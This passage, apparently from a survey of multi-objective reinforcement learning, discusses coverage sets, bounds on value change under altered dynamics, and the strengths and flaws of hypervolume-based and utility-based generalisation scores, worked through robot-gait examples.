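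To find such a set, their algorithm first trains at the extreme weights. For the Hopper, this would give Sprint and Creep, which tie at a speed weight of 0.5 with a utility of 5.5. A weight like this, where the best stored policy changes, is called a corner weight. An older theorem by Cheng shows that the stored set's greatest shortfall always lies at one of these corners, so the algorithm trains there next and finds Lope, whose utility there is 6.5. The new corners are at 0.625 and 0.375. Training at them doesn't improve the set, so it is complete with three policies.

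The optimality result assumes exact values and a training step that finds the best policy at each corner. If training finds only nearly optimal policies, the final set is nearly optimal to the same degree. If the set is unfinished, generalised policy improvement still does at least as well as the best stored policy, and the distance bound still applies.

### Rewards that the weights do not reach

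A robot trained on speed and economy may later have to be quiet. If two gaits have the same speed and economy but one is noisier, their successor features are identical and no choice of weights can favour the quieter one. A later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), shows that some guarantee is possible even for rewards that are not weighted sums of the features. If the new reward is always within $\delta$ of some weighted sum of the old ones, ignoring the difference lowers the return by at most a further $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. That is 20 points out of 100 when $\delta$ is 0.1, so the guarantee is useful only when the missing objective has little effect on the reward.

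Generalised policy improvement depends on adding up weighted rewards step by step, which doesn't work when the utility is non-linear. The agent can still score each stored policy from its value vector if the utility applies to the average return. But if the user cares about the average utility of individual episodes, the value vector isn't enough, because it leaves out how returns vary between episodes.

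A coverage set for linear weights may also lack the policy the user wants, as the Hopper's set lacks Jog. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which multiplies a policy's shortfall from the best attainable value on each objective by that objective's weight, then minimises the largest result. The Hopper's best values are 10 for speed and 9 for economy. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the largest weighted shortfall is 1.5 for Jog, 2.1 for Lope and 2.4 for Sprint, so Tchebycheff scalarisation selects Jog.

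### When the dynamics change

Changed dynamics alter the value vectors themselves. The standard tool for bounding this change is the simulation lemma, which compares one policy in two environments. Usually one environment is an imperfect model of the other, but the lemma applies equally well to two contexts.

Suppose that the rewards are the same in both contexts and lie between 0 and 1. Let $P$ and $\hat{P}$ be the probabilities of each next state under the policy in the two contexts. In every state, the absolute differences between these probabilities add up to at most $\epsilon_{T}$, which is the L1 error. The value of objective $i$ in state $s$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting the two values cancels the immediate reward and leaves:

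$$V_{i}(s) - \hat{V}_{i}(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s)-\hat{P}(s'|s)\big)V_{i}(s') \;+\; \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat{P}(s'|s)\big(V_{i}(s')-\hat{V}_{i}(s')\big)$$

The second sum is an average of value differences, so it is no larger than the largest difference $D_{i}$ over all states. In the first sum, the probability differences add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from $V_{i}$ changes nothing. All values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size, and the first sum is therefore at most $\epsilon_{T}/(2(1-\gamma))$. Putting the two together:

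$$D_{i} \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_{T}}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma D_{i} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad D_{i} \le \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_{T}}{2(1-\gamma)^{2}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_{T} = 0.01$, the bound is $0.0099 / 0.0002 = 49.5$, and the largest possible value is 100. Without the midpoint step, the bound would be 99. The same bound holds for every objective, because all of them depend on the same transitions, and for any linear utility whose weights sum to one. Under this bound, a policy worth 70 on each objective before the dynamics change could be worth anything from 20.5 to 100 afterwards.

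An equally small change in the rewards causes a much smaller loss. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the loss from a transition error grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps here. The loss from a reward error grows only linearly with the horizon, so an error of 0.01 per step changes a value by at most 1.

The standard bound is also looser than necessary. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that its proof counts a fresh error at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They track instead how much the two distributions of states still overlap. Their bound, for unchanged rewards, is:

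$$D_{i} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_{T}/2)}$$

This gives 33.1 for the same numbers. Nobody can improve on it without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct two environments whose values differ by exactly this much. In the first, the agent stays in a good state forever and receives a reward of 1 per step. The second is the same, except that at each step the agent has a 0.5% chance of moving permanently to a state with no reward. This 0.5% corresponds to an L1 error of 0.01 because the L1 error counts the shifted probability twice, once in the state that loses it and once in the state that gains it.

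That worst case is plausible for a hopping robot. A slightly slippery floor might add a 0.5% chance of a fall at each step, and the robot may be unable to get up. Its speed value would then drop from 100 to 66.9. Its economy value might rise, since a fallen robot with idle motors uses no energy. If the economy reward is 0.5 per step while the robot runs and 1 while it lies on the floor, the value vector changes from (100, 50) to (66.9, 66.6). If the robot instead recovered from each slip and lost only one step's reward, its speed value would fall by about 0.5. The transition error is the same size in both cases, so its size alone is a poor predictor of the actual loss.

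Lobel and Parr show that a policy trained in one context falls short of the best policy in another by at most twice the value error. Their argument applies to each weighting separately, so a perfect coverage set from the training context is also a coverage set in the new one, to within that margin.

| L1 transition error | Standard bound on value change | Tight bound on value change | Largest possible loss of the old best policy |
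|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 66.2 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 | no guarantee |

(All rows assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99.)

The transitions could differ by only about 0.0001 to guarantee a loss of no more than one point. Many simulated robots are far outside that range. A deterministic physics simulator calculates a single next state, and if a body part becomes slightly heavier, that state is usually slightly different. The two next-state distributions then don't overlap, so the L1 error is 2, its maximum, and the bound is useless however small the change in mass.

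One remedy is to measure how far apart the next states are, instead of whether they coincide. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) does this with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The resulting bound adds up only the errors along the policy's own path, multiplied by how steeply values can change between neighbouring states. In the paper's example, an agent must cross a room through a narrow gap with a strong wind, and a simulator trained on random movements was inaccurate mainly around the gap and the wall. An error confined to the gap would be serious for a policy that has to get through it, but harmless to one that stays on one side.

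This suggests that a new context may reduce the performance of trade-off policies at one end of the front more than at the other. For example, a robot that creeps may rarely enter the states where low friction matters, while one that sprints enters them constantly. However, the bound requires values to change gradually from state to state, and they may change very sharply near the point where a robot loses its balance.

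### Small errors and the shape of the front

Small changes in value can reverse dominance. Suppose policy A is worth (60, 50) and policy B is worth (59, 49), so A dominates B. If A loses 2 points on both objectives in a new context and B loses nothing, A is worth (58, 48) and B now dominates it. When each value can change by up to $D$, A is certain to keep dominating B only if it started more than $2D$ ahead on every objective. With $D = 33.1$, the lead must exceed 66.2 points, which would be rare between two policies worth considering.

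The front can also change shape without any reversal. Suppose three policies are worth (60, 50), (55, 55) and (50, 60), which lie on a straight line. If the middle one rises to (56, 56), it is the best choice for all speed weights between 0.4 and 0.6. If it falls to (54, 54), it is still on the Pareto front, but it is not the best choice for any linear weights.

If the errors are small, the best policies can change completely while the utilities hardly change. A user with equal weights who still gets the middle policy after it has fallen has a utility of 54 instead of 55. In general, the best attainable utility at any weighting changes by at most $D$, and keeping the old policy loses at most $2D$ in utility.

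### Learning one environment for every preference

The guarantees for changed weights assume that the agent already has good policies. Sample-complexity theory concerns how much experience it needs to learn them. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022), which concerns learning in general, proves that if error bounds hold for each objective separately, they hold for all of them together with only a minor loss of confidence. But an agent with an optimal policy for each objective may still have no good compromise. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with three actions worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). The first two are best for the separate objectives. With equal weights, either of them or any random mixture of the two is worth 0.5, while the third action is worth 0.6.

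Wang's paper contains the sharpest result for linear weights. The learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action it chooses. It knows the reward functions but not the transition probabilities or the user's weights. After it has collected its data, it must be able to provide a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best for any weights, without using the simulator again. Ignoring logarithmic factors in everything except the number of objectives, the number of samples that it needs in the worst case is:

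$$\frac{S A H^{3}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\ \min\{S,\ \log(e\,m)\}$$

$S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, and $m$ is the number of objectives. Wang proves that this many samples are enough and that no method can succeed with substantially fewer. The factor $\log(em)$ is 1 for a single objective, 3.3 for ten and 5.6 for a hundred, whereas the closest earlier bounds grew in proportion to $m$. The guarantee holds for all weights at once, so the user may choose them after seeing the results. It also holds from every starting state, so it still applies if the starting conditions change.

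The learner samples every state-action pair equally often and uses the counts to estimate the transition probabilities. When a user supplies weights, the learner replaces the weighted reward with a close match from a finite list and calculates the best policy for that reward in the estimated model. The proof is more difficult than the method. Wang uses successively finer approximations, built from averages of a limited number of the original rewards, and relies on similar rewards having similar optimal values. This avoids having to guarantee accuracy at every point of a fine grid over the weights, whose size grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

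The other term, $S$, comes from a procedure that works for every possible reward between 0 and 1, including rewards for objectives that were not on the designers' list. An agent that keeps a good model of its environment can therefore adapt to a later demand for quietness, provided that somebody specifies the noise reward. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) treats linear MORL as a special case of reward-free reinforcement learning, which prepares an agent for any reward function in one environment. In the paper's experiments, applying a reward-free method directly to MORL tasks worked poorly, probably because the method put too little effort into the states that mattered for the actual objectives.

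Qiu and colleagues have a comparable result for Tchebycheff scalarisation. Their agent has to play through whole episodes and learn the rewards as well, but it too explores only once and can then find a policy for any preference. The exploration required grows with $1/\varepsilon^{2}$.

All these results assume that the dynamics are the same during data collection and use. Unlimited data from one floor would give the robot a perfect model of that floor. If it then moved to another floor where the transitions differed by 0.01, the tight simulation bound would still allow every value to change by up to 33.1, because more data from the first floor doesn't reduce the difference between the two.

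### Results for several environments

Existing theory covers contexts that the agent can observe and sample in training. If there are finitely many, the context can be added to the state, which multiplies the number of states by the number of contexts, and Wang's theorem applies to this larger environment. The guarantee holds from every starting state, so it holds in every context. But the learner has to sample every context, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a context that was absent from training.

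Beyond the bound that the simulation lemma gives for each weighting, I know of no theorem that limits how far a generalist's set of policies can fall below the Pareto front of an unseen context. One may exist in a neighbouring field. Teoh and colleagues define the goals of generalisation in MORL, but in the main text of their paper they don't prove a bound on how closely an agent can reach them.

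The closest work has a single reward and treats the environments as the objectives. Scheftelowitsch and Hashemi (2017), in *Multi-Objective Approaches to Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Parameters*, look for policies that trade off worst, best and average performance when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) analyses the policy with the best worst-case return over several environments. Such a policy is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy is strictly better in all the environments. However, the worst-case criterion cannot find every Pareto-optimal policy. In the earlier example with two floors and equal weights, Fast has a utility of 7 on the grippy floor and 0 on the slippery one, while Slow has 6 and 5. Neither dominates the other, but the worst-case criterion selects Slow.

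A worst-case policy is guaranteed a minimum return in every environment in the set that the designers specified, including those in which it never trained. It may still be far from the best policy for any given environment, and the guarantee covers only one weighting of the objectives at a time.

The two approaches could be combined by treating each pairing of an objective and an environment as a separate objective. Fast and Slow would then have four values each, two for every floor. The usual definitions of dominance and coverage apply to these longer vectors, but using them requires listing the floors in advance and evaluating each policy on every floor.

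## How generalisation is scored when the result is a set of policies

Existing theory puts few useful limits on how badly trade-off policies can do when the dynamics change, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments, which need a score. With a single reward, experimenters can average the agent's return over the test environments. A MORL agent has several policies, each with its own value vector, so there is no single return to average.

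Suppose a robot trained on many floors has two policies for an unfamiliar one, worth (4, 7) and (7, 4) for speed and economy. Their average return is (5.5, 5.5). A second robot, with a single policy worth (5.5, 5.5), has the same average but offers the user no choice. A third, with policies worth (0, 11) and (11, 0), also has the same average but offers a choice between two extremes. Average return therefore doesn't distinguish the three robots, and neither does utility with equal weights, which is 5.5 for every policy.

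The score therefore has to measure the whole set. Suppose the best known front on this floor is (2, 10), (6, 8) and (10, 2). The calculations below compare the generalist's two policies with this front.

### Hypervolume

Imagine a user who names a minimum speed and a minimum economy. A set of policies satisfies this demand if at least one policy meets both minimums. Hypervolume is the size of the region of demands that the set can satisfy, measured from a reference point $\mathbf{r}$:

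$$\mathrm{HV}(\mathcal{F};\mathbf{r}) = \lambda_k\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v}\in\mathcal{F},\ \mathbf{v}\ge\mathbf{r}} [\mathbf{r},\mathbf{v}]\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of value vectors, $[\mathbf{r},\mathbf{v}]$ is the box with opposite corners at $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, and $\lambda_k$ is area for two objectives, volume for three, and so on. Overlaps between boxes count once, and vectors worse than the reference point on any objective don't count.

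With the reference point at (0, 0), the best front reaches an economy of 10 for speeds up to 2, 8 for speeds from 2 to 6, and 2 for speeds from 6 to 10, so its hypervolume is $2\times10 + 4\times8 + 4\times2 = 60$. The generalist's hypervolume is $4\times7 + 3\times4 = 40$.

Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, explain why hypervolume is popular. If one set is better than another in the sense of Pareto dominance, its hypervolume is larger, and the full Pareto front has the largest hypervolume possible. Other measures of a set's quality lack this guarantee unless they are also based on hypervolume.

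Hayes and colleagues object that a user can't tell what a given rise in hypervolume is worth, and that a policy at the far end of the range can add a lot of volume even if nobody wants it. The result also depends on the reference point. The generalist has 67% of the best front's hypervolume when the reference point is (0, 0), 78% at (−10, −10), and 95% at (−100, −100). A distant reference point adds a large block of easy demands that both sets satisfy, which makes the sets look more alike.

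### Normalised hypervolume and NHGR

Teoh and colleagues remove the arbitrary choice by taking the reference point from the best front itself. For each context $c$, they find the lowest and highest values on each objective anywhere on the best front $\mathcal{F}^{*}_{c}$, and rescale every value vector so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}^{\min}_{c}}{\mathbf{v}^{\max}_{c}-\mathbf{v}^{\min}_{c}}$$

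The normalised hypervolume, $\mathrm{HV}_{\mathrm{norm}}$, is the hypervolume of the rescaled vectors measured from the origin. The Normalised Hypervolume Generalisation Ratio (NHGR) divides the result for the generalist's front $\tilde{\mathcal{F}}_{c}$ by the result for the best front:

$$\mathrm{NHGR}(\tilde{\mathcal{F}}_{c},\mathcal{F}^{*}_{c}) = \frac{\mathrm{HV}_{\mathrm{norm}}(\tilde{\mathcal{F}}_{c})}{\mathrm{HV}_{\mathrm{norm}}(\mathcal{F}^{*}_{c})}$$

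In the example, both objectives run from 2 to 10 on the best front. After normalisation, its policies are (0, 1), (0.5, 0.75) and (1, 0), and their hypervolume is $0.5\times0.75 = 0.375$. The generalist's normalised policies are (0.25, 0.625) and (0.625, 0.25). Each covers an area of 0.15625 and the areas overlap by 0.0625, so their hypervolume is 0.25. The NHGR is $0.25/0.375 = 0.67$.

If users' demands fell at random in the unit square, the best front would satisfy 37.5% of them and the generalist 25%. Some researchers estimate hypervolume from random points like these because the exact calculation becomes slow with many objectives. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a paper on humanoid robot control, draws 200,000 random points and calculates the share that at least one policy matches or beats.

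Teoh and colleagues justify the rescaling on the grounds that raw hypervolume favours objectives measured in large numbers. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that rescaling an objective never changes which of two sets has the larger hypervolume. These positions are compatible. Measuring speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second would make every volume in that environment 100 times larger. This would distort an average over environments with different scales, but not a comparison within one environment, provided the reference point was converted too. The scale cancels in NHGR, so dividing the raw areas measured from (2, 2) gives the same answer, $16/24 = 0.67$. NHGR's distinctive features are therefore its reference point and its division by the best front.

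The division matters because the maximum achievable hypervolume varies between contexts. Even a perfect agent could only reach 0.375 on this floor, but it could score higher in a context whose front bulges further outwards. Without the division, averaging normalised hypervolumes would give more weight to contexts with higher maximums.

Teoh and colleagues illustrate the three scores with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot rewarded for speed and for saving energy. The agent used GPI-LS, an algorithm based on generalised policy improvement. The hard environment combines a slippery floor with heavy back legs and light front legs.

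| Score of the GPI-LS generalist | Default | Hard | Slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw hypervolume | 140,000 | 57,000 | 93,000 |
| Normalised hypervolume | 0.20 | 0.065 | 0.094 |
| NHGR | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Dividing the second row by the third gives ceilings of about 0.77, 0.65 and 0.67, which are close enough that the correction changes little. The default score is 2.5 times the hard one by raw hypervolume, 3.1 times by normalised hypervolume and 2.6 times by NHGR, and all three measures rank the environments in the same order. NHGR is easier to interpret here because a value of 0.10 means that the agent covers a tenth of the volume known to be attainable, whereas a raw hypervolume of 57,000 can't be judged without further information.

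### Expected utility and EUGR

The other family of scores starts from the user's preference weights. The expected utility metric (EUM), which Hayes and colleagues recommend over hypervolume, imagines many users with different utility functions, gives each the policy from the set that suits them best, and averages the resulting utilities. With linear utility it is:

$$\mathrm{EUM}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v}\Big], \qquad \text{EUGR in context } c = \frac{\text{generalist's EUM in } c}{\text{best front's EUM in } c}$$

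The second formula is the Expected Utility Generalisation Ratio (EUGR) of Teoh and colleagues. Suppose there are three kinds of user, equally common:

| Weights (speed, economy) | Best front: policy and utility | Generalist: policy and utility |
|---|---|---|
| (0.25, 0.75) | (2, 10), 8 | (4, 7), 6.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (6, 8), 7 | either, 5.5 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | (10, 2), 8 | (7, 4), 6.25 |
| Average | 7.67 | 6 |

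The EUGR is $6/7.67 = 0.78$, which means that these users' average utility is 78% of what it could have been. The NHGR of 0.67 has no such direct meaning for them.

The ratio depends on how users weight the objectives. It would be 0.79 if every user weighted them equally and 0.70 if each cared about only one, because the generalist is weakest at the extremes. Teoh and colleagues drew 100 weightings uniformly for their benchmark, noting that no particular distribution of users suits such artificial tasks. *One Policy, Many Styles* uses 50 weightings from a distribution that favours lopsided preferences, which would give the same policies different scores.

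EUGR also leaves the objectives in their original units. Teoh and colleagues reason that a user's utility function should already reflect how much each objective matters. That is fair for a real user, but uniformly drawn weights don't reflect this. If the speed values in the example were 100 times larger, the fastest policy would be the best choice for all three users. The EUGR would then fall to 0.70, the ratio of the two top speeds, while the NHGR would stay at 0.67.

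### The ends of the front

When the reference point is set at the front's own minimum on each objective, any policy with the front's lowest value on some objective adds nothing to the hypervolume. On the best front, the policy with value (2, 10) has the lowest speed, so its box has no width, and the box of (10, 2) has no height. All of the best front's normalised hypervolume therefore comes from the middle policy, (6, 8). With two objectives, the policies that add nothing are always the two ends of the front.

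Hayes and colleagues mention that hypervolume can miss policies at the edges. *Hybrid Algorithm for Multi-Objective Optimization by Greedy Hypervolume Maximization* (2015) requires the reference point to be strictly worse than every solution on every objective, because a solution that ties with it on any objective may have no volume and drop out of the comparison.

The consequences can be severe, as shown by some other sets that a generalist might have learned for the same floor. In the third column, the reference point moves to (1, 1), slightly below the front.

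| Generalist's policies | NHGR | Same ratio, reference point (1, 1) | EUGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 7) and (7, 4) | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| (6, 8) only | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| (2, 10) and (10, 2) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| (1.9, 9.9) and (9.9, 1.9) | 0 | 0.37 | 0.94 |

An agent with a single policy gets a perfect NHGR of 1 even though it offers no trade-offs, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a generalist has recovered the whole front. An agent that has exactly learned both ends of the front gets an NHGR of 0, although it has the highest EUGR in the table.

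The last row shows a related problem with policies that fall below the front's minimum on an objective. A policy worth (1.9, 9.9) is almost as good as (2, 10) and lowers the economy-minded user's utility by only 0.1, but it has no volume because its speed is below 2. A policy worth (−50, 9.9) would also have no volume. NHGR therefore doesn't reflect how far a policy falls below the minimum on any objective. This is likely to matter most in difficult contexts, where a generalist's extreme policies may easily be slightly worse than the specialists' on their weaker objective.

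NHGR would be undefined if the best front consisted only of its two ends, because the front's hypervolume would then be zero. It would also be undefined if every policy on the front had the same value on some objective. Teoh and colleagues chose Super Mario Bros. stages that offer rewards on all objectives, since hypervolume would otherwise be zero.

A slightly lower reference point is an easy remedy. *Hypervolume-Optimal μ-Distributions on Line/Plane-based Pareto Fronts in Three Dimensions* (2021) follows a standard suggestion to place it slightly beyond the front's worst values, and explains that a point further away makes the edge of the front count for more than the interior. In the example, the middle policy adds an area of 24 that no other policy covers, wherever the reference point is. The two end policies together add nothing when the reference point is (2, 2), 6 when it is (1, 1),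 and 72 when it is (−10, −10). The choice of reference point therefore determines how much extreme policies count.

*In-Context Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhang, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) cites Teoh and colleagues for a similar ratio but puts the reference point at the worst value anywhere in the search space, so no solution can fall below it. Its system proposes designs for artificial test problems whose worst values are known exactly. For a robot, the worst possible value may be unknown, or so low that almost any set of policies would get a high ratio.

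### Negative utilities

A ratio of utilities makes sense only if zero utility has a fixed meaning. Suppose the designers subtract a fixed charge from both objectives in every episode. No policy changes, every user still prefers the same one, and the generalist is still 1.67 behind the best front on average. But the EUGR changes a great deal:

| Fixed charge on each objective | Best front's EUM | Generalist's EUM | EUGR | NHGR |
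|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.67 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2.67 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.67 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.67 |
| 8 | −0.33 | −2 | 6 | 0.67 |

The last row appears to favour the generalist because both utilities are negative and the generalist's is lower. NHGR doesn't have this problem because its reference point moves with the front.

Negative values are common because rewards for saving fuel or time are usually penalties. Teoh and colleagues report negative average utilities for several agents. Their definition of EUGR sets no lower limit, yet the published ratios for these agents are all zero or slightly above it. They probably replaced negative ratios with zero. If so, the score hides differences among the weaker agents. On LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land safely while saving fuel, the algorithm PCN had an average utility of −4.5 and an EUGR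 of 0.01, while the algorithm Envelope had an average utility of −25.3 and an EUGR of 0.00.

Using a difference instead of a ratio avoids this problem. Hayes and colleagues describe the maximum utility loss, which is the most that any user loses by choosing from the agent's set instead of the best set. In the example, it is 3 under every charge, and the users who lose that much care only about speed or only about economy. However, utility losses are hard to compare across environments with different reward scales, which is why ratios are used.

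### When the two ratios disagree

Teoh and colleagues published both ratios for every algorithm they tested, and these sometimes give very different impressions of the same agent.

| Agent and task | NHGR | EUGR |
|---|---|---|
| GPI-LS on Super Mario Bros. | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| PCN on Super Mario Bros. | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| PCN on Hopper | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| GPI-LS on LunarLander | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| PCN on LunarLander | 0.28 | 0.01 |

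NHGR can be low while EUGR is moderate partly because hypervolume multiplies the shortfalls on each objective, whereas utility adds them. In this benchmark, Super Mario Bros. has three objectives, which are moving forward, collecting coins and raising the game score. If an agent achieved half of what the best front offers on each objective, and the reference point were at zero, its utility would be half of the best but its hypervolume would be only $0.5^3 = 0.125$ of the best. The NHGR and EUGR of GPI-LS are close to these values. The match is only suggestive, because other patterns could produce the same numbers, such as policies that fall below the front's minimum on coins.

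The same effect appears in work on single environments. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) tested a new network design on seven robot tasks, six of which have two objectives. The design's expected utility was about 16% higher than that of the next best method, and its hypervolume was about 35% higher, which is what squaring 1.16 would give. Compared with the algorithm Momba was built on, the gains were 35% and 132%, so squaring doesn't always account for the difference. A reader who saw only the hypervolumes could easily overestimate how much users would gain.

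The LunarLander results show the opposite pattern. PCN covered more than a quarter of the attainable volume but had almost no utility relative to the best front. Its average utility was slightly below zero, so its agents were much like the generalist in the example after a charge of 6, which had a respectable NHGR and an EUGR of zero. The EUGR of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence that PCN's policies were useless, since it mainly shows that their penalties roughly cancelled their rewards.

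Raw hypervolume can hide differences that are visible in the ratios. The three MORL algorithms tested on Super Mario Bros. had average raw hypervolumes between 1.41 and 1.48 million, a spread of about 5%, while their NHGRs ranged from 0.04 to 0.12. A distant reference point would explain this. Hayes and colleagues report a similar result for an agent trained to manage a dam, where the reference point was the worst return seen in all of training. At one stage, expected utility almost doubled while hypervolume rose by 30%. However, the returns they quote for that problem are negative, so it is unclear what a doubling of utility means.

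### Where the best front comes from

Both ratios require the best front for every test context. Nobody knows the true front for a simulated robot, so Teoh and colleagues approximate it by training specialists in each test context, pooling their value vectors and keeping those that no other vector dominates.

Training separate specialists for each test environment takes a lot of computing time. The six tasks have 40 test environments between them, and most of the training runs took one to two days on a single graphics processor. At one day per run, five runs of one specialist algorithm in every test environment would take 200 days, and a good front may require several algorithms. This also discourages researchers from testing in many contexts, although a larger sample would give a better picture of generalisation.

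The quality of the approximation depends on the specialists. Suppose they miss the policy worth (6, 8) and find one worth (5, 6) instead. The best known front is then (2, 10), (5, 6) and (10, 2), and its area above (2, 2) falls from 24 to 12. The generalist's area is still 16, so its NHGR rises from 0.67 to 1.33 even though the generalist hasn't improved. An NHGR above 1 can mean that training on many floors helped the generalist or that the specialists needed more training, and the ratio alone can't distinguish the two. The EUGR is less sensitive in this case, rising only from 0.78 to 0.82.

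Weak specialists can also make a generalist look worse. Suppose they find only (4, 8), (5, 7) and (6, 5), a narrow group of policies all worse than (6, 8). The front's minimum is now (4, 5). The generalist's policy worth (4, 7) only equals that minimum on the first objective, and the one worth (7, 4) is below it on economy, so the NHGR is zero, even though the EUGR is 0.96. As long as utilities are positive, a weaker reference front can only raise the EUGR, but it can move the NHGR in either direction because the front sets both the denominator and the reference point.

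Hayes and colleagues suggest that, when the true front cannot be obtained, researchers can pool the final sets of all the algorithms in a comparison. If the pool includes the generalist's own policies, neither ratio can exceed 1 as long as utilities are positive. In the example where the specialists found (5, 6), pooling would reduce the NHGR from 1.33 to $16/18 = 0.89$. However, an agent's score would then depend on which other agents were compared, and adding a strong agent would lower the others' scores.

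Štafa and colleagues use a simpler reference, dividing every score by the average score of their own method, Momba. A score of 1 then means "as good as Momba" and doesn't show how far the result is from the best front. This is enough to rank methods, but studying generalisation also requires knowing how much better a perfect agent could do.

### From many scores to one

An experiment produces one NHGR for each training run in each test environment. To summarise them, Teoh and colleagues use two statistics recommended by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. The interquartile mean pools the scores from all runs and environments, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, which is 1 for NHGR, and scores above the target count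 as having no shortfall:

$$\text{optimality gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(0,\ 1-x_{j})$$

Here $x_{1},\ldots,x_{n}$ are the individual scores. Agarwal and colleagues wanted a summary that a few extreme results couldn't dominate. One exceptional game can make an ordinary mean high, while a median stays the same even if the agent scores zero on nearly half the games. The interquartile mean isn't inflated by one exceptional game, and it is more stable than a median when there are few runs.

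For generalisation, however, a few terrible results may be what matters. Suppose an agent is trained five times and tested on four floors each time. It scores 0.7 on three of the floors in every run and 0 on the fourth. The zeros make up the lowest quarter of the 20 scores, so the interquartile mean discards them all and comes to 0.7, the same as for an agent that scores 0.7 everywhere. The optimality gap reflects the failure, at 0.475 instead of 0.3, so the two statistics are best read together.

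Together, the interquartile mean and optimality gap can also reveal uneven performance. On Super Mario Bros., the GPI-LS agents had an interquartile mean of 0.07 and an optimality gap of 87.7%, which implies an ordinary mean of 0.123 if no score was above 1. This is well above the interquartile mean, so a few fairly good results must have raised the ordinary mean while most were close to zero.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend reporting a range. They draw runs at random, with replacement and separately for each environment, recalculate the summary, and repeat this many times to see how much it varies. In a study of 26 Atari games, they found that medians needed roughly 50 to 100 runs before the uncertainty became acceptably small, and that interquartile means had much narrower ranges for the same number of runs. Teoh and colleagues trained each algorithm only five times per task, so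 small differences between algorithms deserve little weight. Because the environments stay the same each time, the range reflects only the variation between training runs, not how the agent would have scored on a different selection of floors.

### Who picks the policy

The "max" in the formula for expected utility assigns each user the policy that performed best for them in the test environment. The experimenter needs to know each policy's value vector in that environment to make this choice, but a user whose robot has just arrived on an unfamiliar floor usually doesn't know them.

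Hayes and colleagues warn that errors in the policies' estimated values can lead users to pass over the best policy and to get less than they expected from the one they choose. They recommend a separate, thorough evaluation of each policy before anyone selects one.

Short evaluations may inflate scores. Suppose the policy with a true value of (4, 7) delivers (3, 6) in half its episodes and (5, 8) in the other half, and the other policy varies in the same way. If the experimenter records many single episodes and keeps the undominated results, the generalist's front will almost certainly be (5, 8) and (8, 5). Luck alone then raises its NHGR from 0.67 to 1.13, unless the best front benefits from the same luck. For algorithms based on linear utility, Teoh and colleagues drew new weights for each evaluation episode, so each weighting apparently got one episode. Štafa and colleagues averaged five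 episodes at each of 100 weightings. Agarwal and colleagues describe a related problem in single-reward research, where some authors reported the best score during training and others the final score. On the Atari games, the choice between these procedures made a larger difference than the choice of algorithm.

For an agent that takes the weights as an input, there is a stricter version of expected utility:

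$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the policy that the agent follows when the user enters the weights $\mathbf{w}$, and nobody picks the best policy afterwards. *One Policy, Many Styles* and *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both define the metric this way. *C-MORL* (2024) evaluates stored collections and single networks by slightly different procedures, so two papers that report "expected utility" may have measured different things.

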